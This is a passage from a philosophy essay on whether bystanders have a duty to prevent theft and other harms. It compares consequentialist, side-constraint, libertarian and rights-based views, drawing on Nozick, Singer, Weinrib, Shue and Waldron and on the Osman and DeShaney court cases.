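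This argument is about what a bystander should want, and more is needed to show that she has a duty. Anders's tackle might be admirable but optional. Chappell also had trouble with a commenter's case in which six people are about to kill for fun, and the sixth's success would make the other five fail. He agreed that an impartial bystander should, it seems, prefer that only the sixth succeed, and wasn't sure how to reconcile this with what he had said about the footbridge. Another commenter suggested that Ard could accept an agent-relative constraint against letting someone die as a means. Ard would then have to stop the push too, since holding back would be using the man's death to save the five. Chappell accepted that this was possible, but thought Ard would still regret being close enough to have to help.

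These positions give a bystander different instructions:

| | A murder that helps nobody | A killing that would prevent two murders | Two murders she can prevent only by killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism of rights | Stop it | Let it happen | Kill |
| Nozick's side-constraints | No duty from the constraint | No duty from the constraint | Do not kill |
| Dougherty's agent-neutral rule | No duty from this rule | Stop it | Do not kill |
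| Chappell's reading of constraints | Want it not to happen | Want it not to happen | Do not kill |

### Does the first view demand too much?

Suppose the neighbour's street has twenty unlocked houses, each with 10,000 at stake. With the same invented figures as before, twenty locks would cost her 1,000 a year and save other people 2,000. If nobody else will buy them, it seems she should, and then do the same for the next street. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general objection: a consequentialist must go on giving as long as others gain more than she loses, and is never free of this duty. Some non-consequentialists face the objection too. W. D. Ross believed in independent duties not to kill, lie or break promises, but also thought that we must do the most good we can without violating such a duty.

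A consequentialist probably shouldn't buy the locks. She has to compare them with everything else that 1,000 could buy, not just with keeping the money, and Singer's famine victims need food more than her neighbours need their televisions. The first view may therefore give her few duties to prevent theft, mostly ones that take little money or effort, such as knocking on the window, though it gives her enormous duties to prevent other things.

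One reply is to accept this. Singer agrees that, as things stand, we ought to be working full time to relieve great suffering, and he regards this as a criticism of our ordinary standards, not of his argument. Drawing on J. O. Urmson, he suggests that people condemn theft but not luxury because a society can't survive without norms against killing and stealing but can survive without helping outsiders. He says this might explain the difference in attitude but doesn't justify it. Kagan (1991), in *Précis of The limits of morality*, describes his book as an attack on the belief that there are limits to the sacrifices morality requires and on the belief in constraints. Berkey (2012), in *Against Moderate Morality*, calls the demanding position "Extremism about Demands" and acknowledges that few people hold it.

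Anyone who accepts this view has to give up the usual distinction between duty and admirable sacrifice. A neighbour who exhausts herself protecting strangers does only what she must. The example of the child drowning in a pond is not enough to show this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a case where you only dirty your clothes can't show that you must give up both legs, and few people would be persuaded by a case where you did have to lose them.

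Another reply is to limit how much people must sacrifice to prevent harm. Samuel Scheffler proposed a prerogative that lets people give extra weight to their own interests. Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, reconstructs it as permission to multiply one's own gains and losses by up to some number *M*. If *M* is 10, the neighbour can treat a lock that costs her 50 as though it cost 500. She then has to buy it for someone else only if it would save more than 500 a year, so the contents of the house must be worth more than 50,000.

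But the thief can multiply by 10 too. If the bicycle is worth 50 to him, he may take it as long as the owner loses no more than 500. Kagan's example is a rich uncle whose death would bring his nephew $10,000. Most of us think we needn't pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life, but any *M* large enough to excuse us from paying will also permit the nephew to kill. Eriksson (1991), reviewing Kagan's book in Swedish, gives a version with a million kronor and notes that a person seems to forgo the same sum by rescuing one stranger as by not murdering another for his money.

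One could block these permissions by adding a constraint against doing harm. Scheffler rejects such constraints, and so does Bennett, who accepts a permission to favour one's own concerns but finds no rationale for deontology. Adding the constraint also means giving up the neutrality thesis, because the sacrifice required would then excuse the neighbour but not the thief. The most damaging objection to the first view is that if doing and allowing harm count alike, a limit on required sacrifice that lets the neighbour stay in bed also lets the thief keep the bicycle.

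In *Give Till It Hurts?*, Noggle raises a different problem for a cap on a person's total sacrifices. If Alice has already given as much as the cap requires, it would allow her to walk past a child drowning in a shallow pond.

Liam Murphy replies that each person has to do only a fair share, which is as much as they would have to do if everyone else did their duty. He thinks one person's duty should not become heavier because others neglect theirs. Singer had already discussed a similar argument, that nobody has to give more than £5 because £5 from everyone would be enough for the refugees. He replied that the conclusion holds only if everyone else does give £5, and they won't.

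Murphy's reply leaves some victims without help that others could easily provide. In an example from Victor Tadros, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people could save a third person's life for $20, but one of them refuses to pay his $10. Under Murphy's limit, the other has no duty to pay the full $20. The limit can also fail to protect people from large sacrifices. If two people are drowning and only one person can save them, it does not rule out a duty for that person to die saving them.

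Murphy's reply works especially badly for the prevention of theft. If everyone did their duty, there would be no theft to prevent, so the neighbour's fair share of preventing it would be zero. Murphy could answer that only other people's failures to help are relevant, not the thief's failure to refrain from stealing. But that answer is hard to reconcile with the first view, on which the thief's duty and the neighbour's both come from the badness of the owner's loss.

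## Second view: a prohibition governs only one's own conduct

On the first view, the thief and the neighbour have the same duty, to keep the bicycle on the porch, so any limit on what she must sacrifice to fulfil it also applies to him. On the second view, each has a separate duty not to take the bicycle, and the neighbour is already fulfilling hers as she stands at her window. Any further duty she has comes from something other than the wrongness of theft.

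### Limits and goals

Nozick's side constraints are the best-known version of this idea. A side constraint limits how a person may pursue any goal. "Do not steal" applies whether someone wants a bicycle, wants to give bicycles to orphans or wants to reduce theft. It doesn't require anyone to make reducing theft a goal.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick uses side constraints to argue that one can consistently support an "ultraminimal state", which forbids people to use force except in immediate self-defence but protects only those who buy its protection. Its supporter believes that protecting rights is the only legitimate function of a state, yet accepts that this one will let thieves rob people who haven't paid. Nozick replies that this seems inconsistent only if we assume that anyone who cares about rights must want as few violations as possible. The supporter may think instead that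 forcing people to pay for a stranger's protection violates their rights, while failing to protect them does not. Nozick adds that a consistent position may still be unacceptable.

The neighbour can likewise think that theft is a serious wrong, and that she would wrong the owner by stealing, without thinking that she wrongs the owner by going back to bed.

But side constraints don't rule out a duty to prevent harm. Nozick describes a view that combines them with a goal, in which people must do whatever best achieves the goal without breaking a constraint. If the goal were less theft, the neighbour would have to knock on the window but could not steal one bicycle to prevent the theft of two others. Nozick says he doesn't mean to imply that morality contains any goals people must pursue. Someone who thinks it does would need a separate argument for the goal.

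Korsgaard (1993) thinks that even the label "side-constraints" concedes too much to utilitarians, because it makes a duty look like a restriction on how one may pursue some end, as if the purpose of morality were to bring something about. The thief's duty not to steal doesn't seem to restrict a project of his, since he may have no project that night except stealing the bicycle.

The second view forbids some things a bystander might do short of stealing or killing. McNaughton and Rawling, in *On Defending Deontology* (1998), write that someone who thinks it wrong to kill the innocent is committed to not doing "or sanctioning" such killings, even to reduce their number. On this formulation, Chappell's deontologist Ard breaks the constraint himself when he shouts "Push!" at the man on the footbridge, because he is urging someone to kill, though a spectator who says nothing hasn't obviously sanctioned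 anything.

### Separate lives

Nozick argues that rights are limits rather than goals because people are separate individuals. A person can reasonably accept pain at the dentist to avoid a worse toothache later, since the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. A utilitarian thinks that society should likewise impose a cost on one person to spare others a greater one. Nozick objects that society isn't a large person who feels both the cost and the benefit. There are only individuals, and if one of them suffers so that others gain, nothing compensates him.

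In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Nozick, Eric Mack points out that a utilitarian doesn't have to believe in a large social person. She can hold that it makes sense to accept a smaller cost to avoid a greater one, whoever bears them, and that the dentist's patient is a special case in which one person bears both. To resist her, Nozick has to hold that a benefit can outweigh a cost only when both fall within the same life. Even then, Mack notes, he needs a further step to get from the claim that nobody has to sacrifice herself for other people to the claim that nobody may sacrifice her for them. Mack thinks Nozick offers suggestive material for the second claim but no compelling case.

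One way to supply the step starts from Scheffler's prerogative to favour one's own interests. The prerogative is of little use to a woman if everyone else may force her to live for the general good, so anyone who grants it to her has some reason to forbid others to override it. This would also answer the thief who multiplies his own gains by 10 and concludes that he may take the bicycle. Taking it would override the owner's freedom to use her things for her own ends.

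None of this shows that the neighbour may stay in bed. In *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), Richard Arneson accuses Nozick of sliding between "to some extent" and "entirely". The charge seems fair in her case. That she has only one life is a good reason not to treat her as a security guard for the whole street, but it gives little reason to think she can't owe anyone the five seconds it takes to knock on a door.

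### Answering for what one does

Another argument for the second view is that each of us is specially responsible for what he does, and not in the same way for what other people do. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams imagines that Jim comes upon a captain who is about to have twenty villagers shot. If Jim shoots one villager himself, the captain will let the others go. Williams thinks utilitarians oversimplify this choice by leaving out that special responsibility. If Jim refuses and the captain shoots all twenty, the captain has killed them.

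Thomas Nagel ties the special responsibility to what a person aims at. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he imagines that your friends are badly hurt in a car crash and you can get them to a hospital only by twisting a small child's arm, so that his frightened grandmother will hand over her car keys. You would have to aim at the child's pain, twisting harder if he wasn't screaming enough. On Nagel's account, the constraint forbids aiming at his pain in this way. A neighbour who keeps quiet because she hopes the owner will lose her bicycle may be aiming at the theft, while one who only wants to sleep is not. This version of the second view might therefore condemn the first neighbour without condemning the second.

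Williams thinks that Jim should probably shoot, despite Jim's special responsibility for his own acts. If that responsibility doesn't settle whether Jim may kill one man to save nineteen, it can hardly settle whether a woman may ignore a theft she could stop without any sacrifice.

Using it for that purpose is also somewhat circular. Singer can agree that people answer only for their own conduct, because he thinks walking past a drowning child is itself bad conduct. Benson, in *Misfeasance as an Organizing Normative Idea in Private Law*, defends the common-law rule that strangers have no duty to rescue one another, but he rejects the excuse that the bystander did nothing, because the bystander chose to use his time and abilities for something else. So the neighbour can't defend her choice by saying that she is responsible only for what she does. She has to show that she didn't owe the owner,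 or anyone else, a different choice.

### What Harry may not do to Tom

In Goodin's example of the debt, Harry has no duty to help Tom repay Dick, but he does have a duty not to prevent Tom from repaying him. Goodin argues that we have a general duty to let others do their duty. Harry would break it if he locked Tom in the garage as a joke when Tom was setting off for Dick's house with the $100.

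Goodin grounds this duty in both agency and outcomes. When Tom goes to pay Dick because he owes him the money, he exercises his capacity to act morally, and other people should respect that. It is also ordinarily good when people do what they ought, and here Dick gets his $100. Both reasons are pro tanto, so they can be outweighed. If Tom had promised to help with a burglary, for example, Harry would do well to lock the garage to stop him.

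Goodin needs the outcome ground as well as the agency ground to meet one objection. Harry might argue that once he has turned the key, Tom is unable to pay, and since "ought" implies "can", Tom no longer has a duty for anyone to obstruct. Goodin replies that Harry has still blocked a good outcome that would otherwise have been available. He also thinks that Harry owes his duty mainly to Dick, who was waiting for the money, not to Tom.

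In the case of theft, Goodin's duty requires very little of the neighbour. She must not dare a hesitating thief to go ahead, or block the gate if he repents and brings the bicycle back, but the duty does not require her to stop him from stealing.

This lesser duty derives from another person's duty. Goodin distinguishes it from a case in which everyone has a duty to bring about good results, which Tom fulfils by paying and Harry fulfils by leaving Tom alone. In that case, both duties have the same source and neither depends on the other. The first view explains the thief's duty and the neighbour's in this way.

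But why should Harry's duty stop at keeping out of the way? If it is good that Dick gets his money, Harry has some reason to lend Tom a coat. Goodin doesn't think that the difference between helping and not hindering matters in itself. What matters is what usually goes with it. Keeping out of the way usually costs nothing, whereas helping does, and Harry could also help so much that Tom never does his duty at all, for example by paying Dick himself. (Goodin leaves out opportunity costs here. Nobody thinks that a duty not to rob a bank becomes too demanding when there is a million dollars in it.)

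Knocking on a window takes almost no effort, and it leaves the thief to decide whether to walk away. Goodin also doubts whether deliberate wrongdoing counts as moral agency, so respect for the thief's agency is a weak objection to interrupting him. When helping is this easy, Goodin's two grounds seem to favour it. They support a firm line between hindering and helping only where helping is burdensome or intrusive.

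### The moderate form: a separate duty to help

Most people who hold the second view think that the neighbour has a duty of beneficence, a general duty to help other people, alongside the prohibitions on harming them. On this moderate form of the view, she may well have to knock on the glass, but that duty comes from beneficence, not from the wrongness of theft.

Kant's duty of beneficence is a standard example. Weinrib (1980) explains in *The Case for a Duty to Rescue* that Kant thought reason requires everyone to adopt a policy of helping others, but that no rule can fix exactly how much each person must do or for whom. The duty leaves a "play-room for doing more or less". The duty not to steal leaves no such room, because even one theft violates it.

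The neighbour's duty differs from the thief's because it comes from beneficence. It requires her to protect the bicycle from the gale as much as from the thief, and it can weaken for reasons that would not excuse the thief. It is weaker if the bicycle is a wreck or the thief has a knife. She also has some choice about when to help, so if she has spent the week nursing a sick friend, she may perhaps leave the bicycle to somebody else.

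In an easy case like hers, the moderate form and the first view may therefore require the same thing of her. They differ when preventing harm is expensive, and when she could prevent it only by causing harm herself. Someone who holds the moderate form can let her keep her savings without letting the thief keep the bicycle, because he thinks the reason not to harm people is stronger than the reason to help them. He must explain why it is stronger, but at least a limit on what people must do to help others doesn't automatically limit what they must do to avoid harming them.

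### The strict form: no enforceable duty without a tie

Libertarians think that respect for individual rights leaves very little that anyone may force other people to do. They often hold a stricter view, on which the neighbour has no enforceable duty to protect the owner unless she has a special tie to her. Long (1993), in *Abortion, Abandonment, and Positive Rights*, calls a duty enforceable if it would be legitimate to force the person to do it.

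A person can reject all enforceable duties of rescue without believing that people may behave as selfishly as they like, and can even accept a morality as demanding as Singer's. William Godwin, an eighteenth-century utilitarian whom Weinrib discusses, thought that everyone must devote all their resources to helping others and attempt a rescue even at extreme personal sacrifice. He also thought that the government must not compel anyone to do so, because people need to exercise their own judgment to develop morally.

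George H. Smith goes further. In Liberty Matters' *On Duty Perfect and Imperfect*, he discusses the claim that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass believed in a duty to defend other people's rights. Smith agrees that we have a right to defend them but denies that we have a duty to. He says a right does imply a duty in someone, but here it is the duty of third parties not to interfere by force with a just defence. If the neighbour tackles the thief, a passer-by must not pull her off him, but it doesn't follow that the neighbour had a duty to tackle him.

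Smith compares this with self-defence. A pacifist who would rather die than fight back has a right to defend himself but no duty to do so. That isn't very good evidence that there is no duty to defend others, because a pacifist who stood by while someone killed his neighbour would be giving up her life rather than his own.

Smith also finds the idea of a duty to defend everyone's rights close to incoherent, because nobody could apply it consistently to the whole of humanity. This is a good objection to an unlimited duty, but not to a duty to defend people who are nearby and easy to help.

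Mack gives the strict form a clearer basis. According to his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Nozick and the anarchists he was arguing with agreed that having a right is distinct from having a right to its protection. On their view, people are born with rights against theft but acquire a right to protection only through some special interaction, usually a contract. Since there has never been a general contract for everyone to protect everyone else, most people have to buy protection, as the owner did when she hired the guard. Jan Narveson argues similarly about famine in *We Don't Owe Them a Thing!* (2003), where he praises charity towards distant strangers but denies that we owe it to them as a matter of justice unless we helped to cause their plight.

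Libertarians disagree about which ties are enough to create a positive obligation. Kinsella (2011), in *objectivists on positive parental obligations and abortion*, suggests that a libertarian could hold that parents have positive obligations to their children. *Libertarianism, positive obligations and property abandonment* considers a harder case, whether a mother who no longer wants her baby must at least leave it on the church steps, where someone willing to look after it will find it. If she must, the paper concedes, libertarianism contains at least one positive obligation. Parents rarely contract to care for their children, so a libertarian who thinks positive obligations arise only from contracts has trouble explaining even this one.

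### The pilot who goes on strike

To test the strict form, Long imagines Stan, a charter pilot who flies without a copilot. Like anyone else, Stan has a right to stop working. He goes on strike in mid-flight and parachutes out, leaving behind passengers who can't fly the plane. When people accuse him of murder, he replies that he merely let the passengers die. He says he had no enforceable duty to help them, only a duty to leave them alone, which he fulfilled.

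Long is a libertarian of a kind himself and accepts Stan's premise that nobody has a basic right to other people's help. But he thinks that Stan, by taking his passengers thousands of feet up and then leaving, has killed them without their consent. They agreed to go only on the understanding that he would bring them down again. So it would be legitimate to force Stan to land the plane before he resigned.

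His duty to keep flying is therefore part of his duty not to kill. Long gives a simpler example. Frieda drives round a corner and sees Roscoe crossing the road. She can avoid running him over only by turning the wheel, so she must turn it. Turning the wheel is a positive act, but she owes it to Roscoe because of a negative duty. Long calls Roscoe's right to this act a derivative positive right, and the strict form is consistent with any number of such rights.

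Long's general principle is that if one person voluntarily puts another in a situation where he will die without the first person's help, withholding that help is killing. In *Libertarianism and child neglect*, a blog post by a stricter libertarian, thiagovscoelho (2026) objects that this counts too many people as killers. Suppose an employer fires a very poor worker, who will starve unless the employer keeps paying him. It would be odd to say that the employer kills him by not paying. thiagovscoelho suggests adding "without his consent" to the principle. But then it no longer covers Stan, because his passengers boarded willingly. What he owes would depend instead on the penalties in his contract with the airline.

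That can't be right about Stan. Even if his contract set the penalty for leaving early at a month's pay, he wouldn't be free to leave the cockpit by paying it. Long had already addressed the passengers' consent by pointing out that they agreed to fly with a pilot who would land.

The fired worker is a better objection, but a defender of the strict form can answer it with Weinrib's test for separating doing harm from failing to prevent it. Weinrib compares a driver who doesn't brake in time with a man who doesn't throw a rope to someone drowning. Each could have prevented the injury by acting. But the driver helped to create the danger, whereas the swimmer would have been drowning even if the man with the rope had stayed at home. By this test, Stan created his passengers' danger, since without him they would have been safe on the ground. The employer didn't create the worker's danger if the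 worker would have been just as poor without ever having had the job.

The test doesn't depend on fault or on having started the danger. Weinrib thinks that a driver who blamelessly knocks down a road sign and leaves its metal post in the road is in a different position from other motorists who see it, because he made the hazard. Someone who hides the rope from other rescuers has made the swimmer's position worse, even if he didn't put the swimmer in danger. So if our neighbour borrowed the bicycle that afternoon and left it unlocked, or told the guard to go home, she can have a duty to stop the theft without any general duty to protect people.

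The case of the striking pilot doesn't refute the strict form, but only because Stan isn't a bystander. Suppose he has already jumped and a passenger is calling for help on the radio. A flying instructor on the ground hears her and could talk her through the landing. The instructor didn't put anyone in the air and has no contract with the airline. On the strict form, he may switch off the radio, and nobody may force him to switch it on again.

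### The case for easy rescue

Weinrib argues that the law should require people like the instructor to help. His proposed duty applies only in an emergency, and only when the rescuer can help without significant inconvenience. He supports it on utilitarian grounds and also on Kantian ones, which matter more here because libertarians often appeal to Kant themselves. The Kantian argument runs roughly as follows:

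1. A person needs life and health to pursue any purposes at all.
2. If she claims a moral right to pursue her purposes, she also claims a right to the life and health that this requires.
3. She can't make a moral claim for herself that she denies to others, so she must recognise the same right in them.
4. She therefore has a duty to safeguard other people's lives and health, though not at the price of giving up her own purposes.

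Weinrib thinks this duty can be quite demanding. He borrows an example from the historian Thomas Macaulay, in which a surgeon in Calcutta is the only person able to perform an operation in Meerut, hundreds of miles away. The surgeon might be morally required to go, but Weinrib wouldn't let a court send him, because the journey would be far more than a slight inconvenience.

The legal scholar Richard Epstein had argued that no such limit would hold. If the law can force a man to throw a rope, it can force him to give $10 to a charity whenever the gift would almost certainly save a life. And if inconvenience is the only obstacle to a rescue, the victim can offer to pay the rescuer for it, so the law would end up forcing people to sell their services. Epstein accepted that a refusal to rescue could be outrageous, but denied that a legal system was outrageous for permitting it.

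Weinrib replies that an emergency picks out particular people. Millions of people could give to famine relief, and millions need it, so a court has no fair way to decide who must give to whom. When a swimmer is drowning in front of one man with a rope, a court can tell who must help whom. Throwing the rope also requires almost nothing of the man, so it doesn't interfere with his own purposes. As for payment, Weinrib thinks that an emergency is already outside the ordinary market, because a drowning person can't buy a rescue on ordinary commercial terms.

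Weinrib answers the worry that judges couldn't tell a rescue from a charitable gift. But this does little to reassure a libertarian who fears for her money, since he agrees that the rich owe something to the starving and that legislatures, rather than courts, should work out how much and collect it through taxes.

A libertarian can also resist the Kantian argument at an earlier step. When a person claims a right to pursue her purposes, she may be claiming only that others must leave her body alone. If so, that is all she has to grant them, and step 4 doesn't follow. Weinrib needs her to claim that others must keep her alive. Perhaps anyone who imagines herself drowning would claim this, but a libertarian could consistently refuse, as long as she wouldn't complain if no one rescued her.

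Benson reaches a similar conclusion without being a libertarian. He argues that the swimmer's right against a stranger is that he not interfere with her body as it is, which in this case means a body in danger of drowning. A stranger who walks on leaves her body as he found it. If the law made him throw the rope, it would force him to give her a benefit that she had no right to from him. Benson thinks this restriction belongs to private law, which governs what individuals owe one another. He thinks it is compatible with principles of distributive justice, and that people may still blame the stranger morally.

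Even if Weinrib is entirely right, this would change little in the bicycle case. His Kantian argument gives life and health special standing because every purpose depends on them, and he denies that standing to ordinary possessions. On his view, the neighbour would have to call an ambulance if the owner were having a heart attack on the porch, but she would not have to save the bicycle. His argument applies equally whether the swimmer fell into the water or somebody pushed her.

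Benson assumes that people's only rights against strangers are rights to keep them out. If the swimmer also had a right to the rope, the man who threw it would be giving her what he owed her, not a benefit beyond what was hers.

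## Third view: protection is owed to the victim

On Benson's view, a stranger may walk away from a drowning swimmer because her right against strangers only forbids them to interfere with her body. On the third view, she may also have a right to be thrown a rope. Her interest in staying alive makes it wrong to push her in, and the same interest might be strong enough to give a man with a rope a duty to throw it. Both duties would come from her right, so his duty to throw the rope would not follow from the prohibition on pushing her. If he walked on, he would wrong her.

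The bicycle's owner may be in a similar position. The thief owes it to her not to take the bicycle, and the neighbour may owe it to her to knock on the window. On the first view, too, the neighbour should knock, but only because the loss would be bad. If the neighbour owes it to the owner, the owner can release her from the duty. Once the owner has told her not to worry about the bicycle, the neighbour can go back to bed, even if the loss would be just as bad as before.

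### One right, three duties

Shue (1980), in *Basic Rights*, a book about American foreign policy, argues that every basic right gives rise to three duties:

- to avoid depriving people of what they have a right to
- to protect them from others who would deprive them of it
- to aid them if they lose it all the same.

If people have a right not to be assaulted, everyone must refrain from hitting people, someone must stop those who try, and someone must help the injured. *The Structure of Human Rights* (Phillips, 2020) identifies Shue's three duties as the basis of the formula "respect, protect, fulfil" that human rights institutions now use.

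Many people would accept all three duties for a right to food but think a right not to be assaulted is different, because everyone could respect it simply by not assaulting anyone. Shue replies that people who demand physical security are usually asking to be protected, not just left alone. Some people will attack others whatever morality requires, so a demand for security is a demand for police, criminal courts, prisons, trained staff, and taxes to pay for all this.

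That shows that people need protection to be secure, but it doesn't yet show that they have a right to it. Nozick could agree about the police and still say that people have to buy their protection.

Shue's definition of a moral right seems to rule this out. As Phillips quotes it, a moral right gives someone the basis for a justified demand that society guarantee her actual enjoyment of something against standard threats. By that definition, a right not to be assaulted includes protection from assault, and a libertarian will reject the definition. Shue says in an endnote that he puts the definition first only to sketch where the book is going. He drew it from his detailed discussion of rights to security, subsistence and liberty, and he doesn't insist that every moral right fits it. So the argument depends on those cases. They make it plausible that a right not to be assaulted is worth little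 where anyone can assault you with impunity, but a libertarian can reply that many rights are worth little to people who can't afford to defend them.

Joseph Raz's theory of rights supplies a premise that would close this gap. For Raz, a person has a right when some interest of hers is a sufficient reason to hold someone else under a duty. The same interest might justify more than one duty. If a woman's interest in not being beaten is important enough to put her attacker under a duty not to beat her, it might also be important enough to put a policeman under a duty to protect her, and then she has a right against each of them. *Are There Any Positive Rights?* defends a similar conclusion against Nozick and others, that if people have a natural right not to be killed, they must also have a natural right not to be allowed to die.

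Raz doesn't go that far. In *The Nature of Rights*, Raz (1988) observes that many rights ground duties that fall short of securing what the right is a right to. A right to personal security grounds duties not to assault, rape or imprison people, but not a duty to protect them from every accident or injury. An interest can justify one duty but be too weak to justify a more burdensome one.

### Waves of duties

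In *Rights and Human Rights*, Waldron uses torture to illustrate an idea from his 1989 article "Rights in Conflict", that a single right can give rise to successive "waves of duties". Anyone in a position to torture people has a duty not to. Because some will do it anyway, others have duties to investigate allegations and bring torturers to justice. Still others must train the police and security forces, and organise things so that torture is less likely. The right can also support duties nobody has thought of yet, if circumstances change and people's interest in not being tortured requires something new.

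Waldron thinks property rights work the same way. His right to his house gives rise to a standard set of duties, all of which serve his interest in the house. A right to a bicycle would presumably work the same way.

This makes conflicts between rights hard to avoid. Duties not to burgle people never conflict with one another, but duties to protect them can. If two burglaries are in progress and the town has one patrol car, one household must go without protection. On Waldron's account, both households have the same right to protection, and the police must decide which duty to fulfil.

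Phillips doubts that one right can ground so many duties, because people sometimes release others from only one of them. Suppose again that the owner has told the neighbour not to bother about the bicycle. The thief is still not allowed to take it. If one right grounded both duties, the owner would have either waived it, which would seem to free the thief to take the bicycle, or kept it, which would seem to leave the neighbour with a duty to protect it. Phillips concludes that each duty needs a right of its own. The owner has one right that nobody steal the bicycle and another that her neighbour protect it, and she has waived only the second.

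A defender of waves could reply that the owner keeps her right and cancels one of the duties it grounds. This seems reasonable, and it may be only a different way of counting rights, but the count matters to the inference. If Phillips is right, someone who has established the owner's right against theft still has to establish her right to protection, and can't derive it just by describing the first right more fully.

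Preda (2024) raises a more serious worry in *Interest-Based Rights, Peremptoriness, and Exclusionary Reasons*, arguing that rights based on interests turn out to be goals, which may or may not give anyone a specific duty. People usually think of rights as firmer than that. The owner's right against the thief doesn't depend on how convenient it is for him to leave the bicycle alone. If her right to the neighbour's help does depend on convenience, then the same interest produces a firm duty not to steal and a weaker duty to help. The third view can accept this difference, but it has to explain it by something other than the fact that the victim has a right.

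### Who has to protect?

Everyone has a duty not to steal the bicycle, but it would be pointless for the whole town to turn up at the gate to protect it, so we have to work out who in particular has the duty to protect. Waldron quotes Raz's remark that one can know that a right exists without knowing "who is bound by duties based on it". He sees this as an advantage, because if we think some interest is important, we have a reason to find out who can serve it.

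According to *Criticisms of Shue*, a set of university course notes, Onora O'Neill sees this as a defect because she thinks the holder of a genuine right must be able to claim and waive it, and a person can't claim anything if nobody in particular owes it to her. Shue replies that rights to security have the same problem as rights to food, since both require someone to take positive steps. His reply challenges critics who reject a right to food but accept a right to police protection, but it doesn't answer critics who reject both, or say who must protect whom.

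The state is the obvious candidate to owe this protection. Attanasio (2015) argues that it is the fiduciary of the people in its legal territory, meaning that it must serve their purposes somewhat as a trustee manages a child's money. Almost everyone needs to be safe from violence to pursue their other plans, so a state that left them unprotected would breach its duty as a fiduciary. On this account, the state has a duty to protect these people because of its relationship with them. The neighbour, who is nobody's trustee, would have such a duty only for some other reason.

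States can also be too weak to protect people, or can themselves attack them. Hattori (2023), in *Third Party Duty of Justice*, agrees with O'Neill that other bodies, including charities, companies and international networks, may then be better placed to act. But O'Neill allocates duties by capability, and Hattori thinks this leaves out the individuals who have to do the work. Hattori proposes that people take on a duty to protect others from grave abuses when they accept a role connected with human rights. An official who works on sanctions against foreign torturers has such a role. A private citizen who campaigns for the sanctions may be acting on a humanitarian duty, but not on the duty that comes with such a role.

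Thomas Pogge doesn't add a duty to protect. Pogge (1995) considers a society in which people can't rely on some basic good because those in authority threaten to take it. Its members have a negative duty not to take part in imposing unjust institutions on one another, and they violate it if they don't do what they reasonably can to support reform. So if the police in our town are themselves stealing bicycles, the neighbour may have to do something, such as vote or write letters, because she must not help to impose a corrupt police force on her fellow citizens. On this argument, a duty to refrain can require a good deal of action, but it doesn't require her to go to the window, because she has no part in the thief's plans.

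### Two courts on the duty to protect

Courts have had to decide what the state owes to particular victims. *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case before the European Court of Human Rights, concerned a London schoolteacher who became obsessed with a teenage pupil, Ahmet Osman. The teacher's behaviour grew increasingly alarming over months, and the school reported much of it to the police. He then shot Ahmet and killed Ahmet's father. The family argued that the police had failed to protect their right to life.

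The judges agreed that the right to life requires more of a state than not killing people. It must have an effective criminal law, with police and courts behind it, and must sometimes take practical steps to protect a particular person. They also wanted to avoid placing an impossible burden on the police, so they set out a test. A state violates the right if both of these conditions hold:

- The authorities knew, or ought to have known, of "a real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified individual from someone else's criminal acts.
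- They failed to take measures within their powers that, judged reasonably, might have been expected to avoid the risk.

The Osmans lost on this point because the judges weren't persuaded that the police knew or ought to have known, at any decisive stage, that the teacher was a real and immediate danger to the family's lives.

Nine years earlier, in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the US Supreme Court had refused to recognise a duty of this kind under the American constitution. *Affirmative Duties, Systemic Harms* recounts that social workers had documented abuse of four-year-old Joshua DeShaney by his father but did not permanently remove him from his father's custody. His father then beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to "deprive any person of life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". The majority read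 this as limiting what states may do to people, not as requiring states to protect people from one another. In the majority's view, Joshua's father had harmed him, and the officials had at most "stood by and did nothing".

The difference between the two decisions is weaker evidence about morality than it looks. The European judges were interpreting an article that begins "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law", while the American judges were interpreting the Fourteenth Amendment, which has no such sentence. The Supreme Court also recognised that a state owes some protection to people it holds in custody, and left Wisconsin free to create a wider duty in its own law. So one can think both that the majority read the amendment correctly and that the social workers wronged Joshua terribly.

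The phrase "did nothing" is also doubtful, and *Affirmative Duties, Systemic Harms* objects that it misdescribes the government's part in Joshua's life. In his dissent, Justice William Brennan pointed out that Wisconsin had set up a system through which doctors, neighbours and police officers were supposed to report child abuse. People who had reported it would naturally think that it was being dealt with. A state that tells everyone to leave a problem to its social workers is rather like the man who hides the rope from other rescuers. If so, the county may have had a duty to Joshua because of what it had already done, even if it had no general duty to protect children.

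### Can a state say that it merely allowed a harm?

Some legal theorists go further than Brennan and argue that the distinction between doing and allowing harm makes no moral difference for a state, even if it matters for individuals. Hosein disagrees in *Doing, Allowing, and the State*. He describes a driver who can reach five drowning people only by running over a man lying in the road. Most people think the driver must not do this, even if the driver is a police officer on duty. Hosein infers that state agents, like private people, have a stronger duty not to harm than to protect.

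Stephen Holmes and Cass Sunstein offer an argument similar to Shue's. A state can't avoid imprisoning innocent people by doing nothing. It needs rules of evidence, judges to apply them and officials to watch the police, all of which require money and effort. So the duty not to imprison the innocent, they argue, is no more negative than the duty to protect people from crime. Hosein replies that they have confused doing harm with performing an action. A state may have to do a great deal to avoid harming someone, just as Long's driver Frieda must turn the wheel to avoid hitting Roscoe, but if it failed, it would still be the one harming him.

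This also limits what Shue's observation about police and courts can prove. The observation shows that the duty to avoid harm and the duty to protect people both take work, but not that they have equal weight.

Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule make a different argument, about the death penalty. Suppose that each execution would deter eighteen murders. A government that knows this and uses only imprisonment has chosen policies under which more people die, so Sunstein and Vermeule argue that it is as deeply involved in those deaths as it would be in an execution. Hosein thinks this shows only that fewer people would have died if the government had acted differently, not that the government killed the victims. If he accidentally trips a woman at an airport and a stranger murders her while she waits for the next flight, she would have lived if he hadn't tripped her, but it was the stranger who killed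 her.

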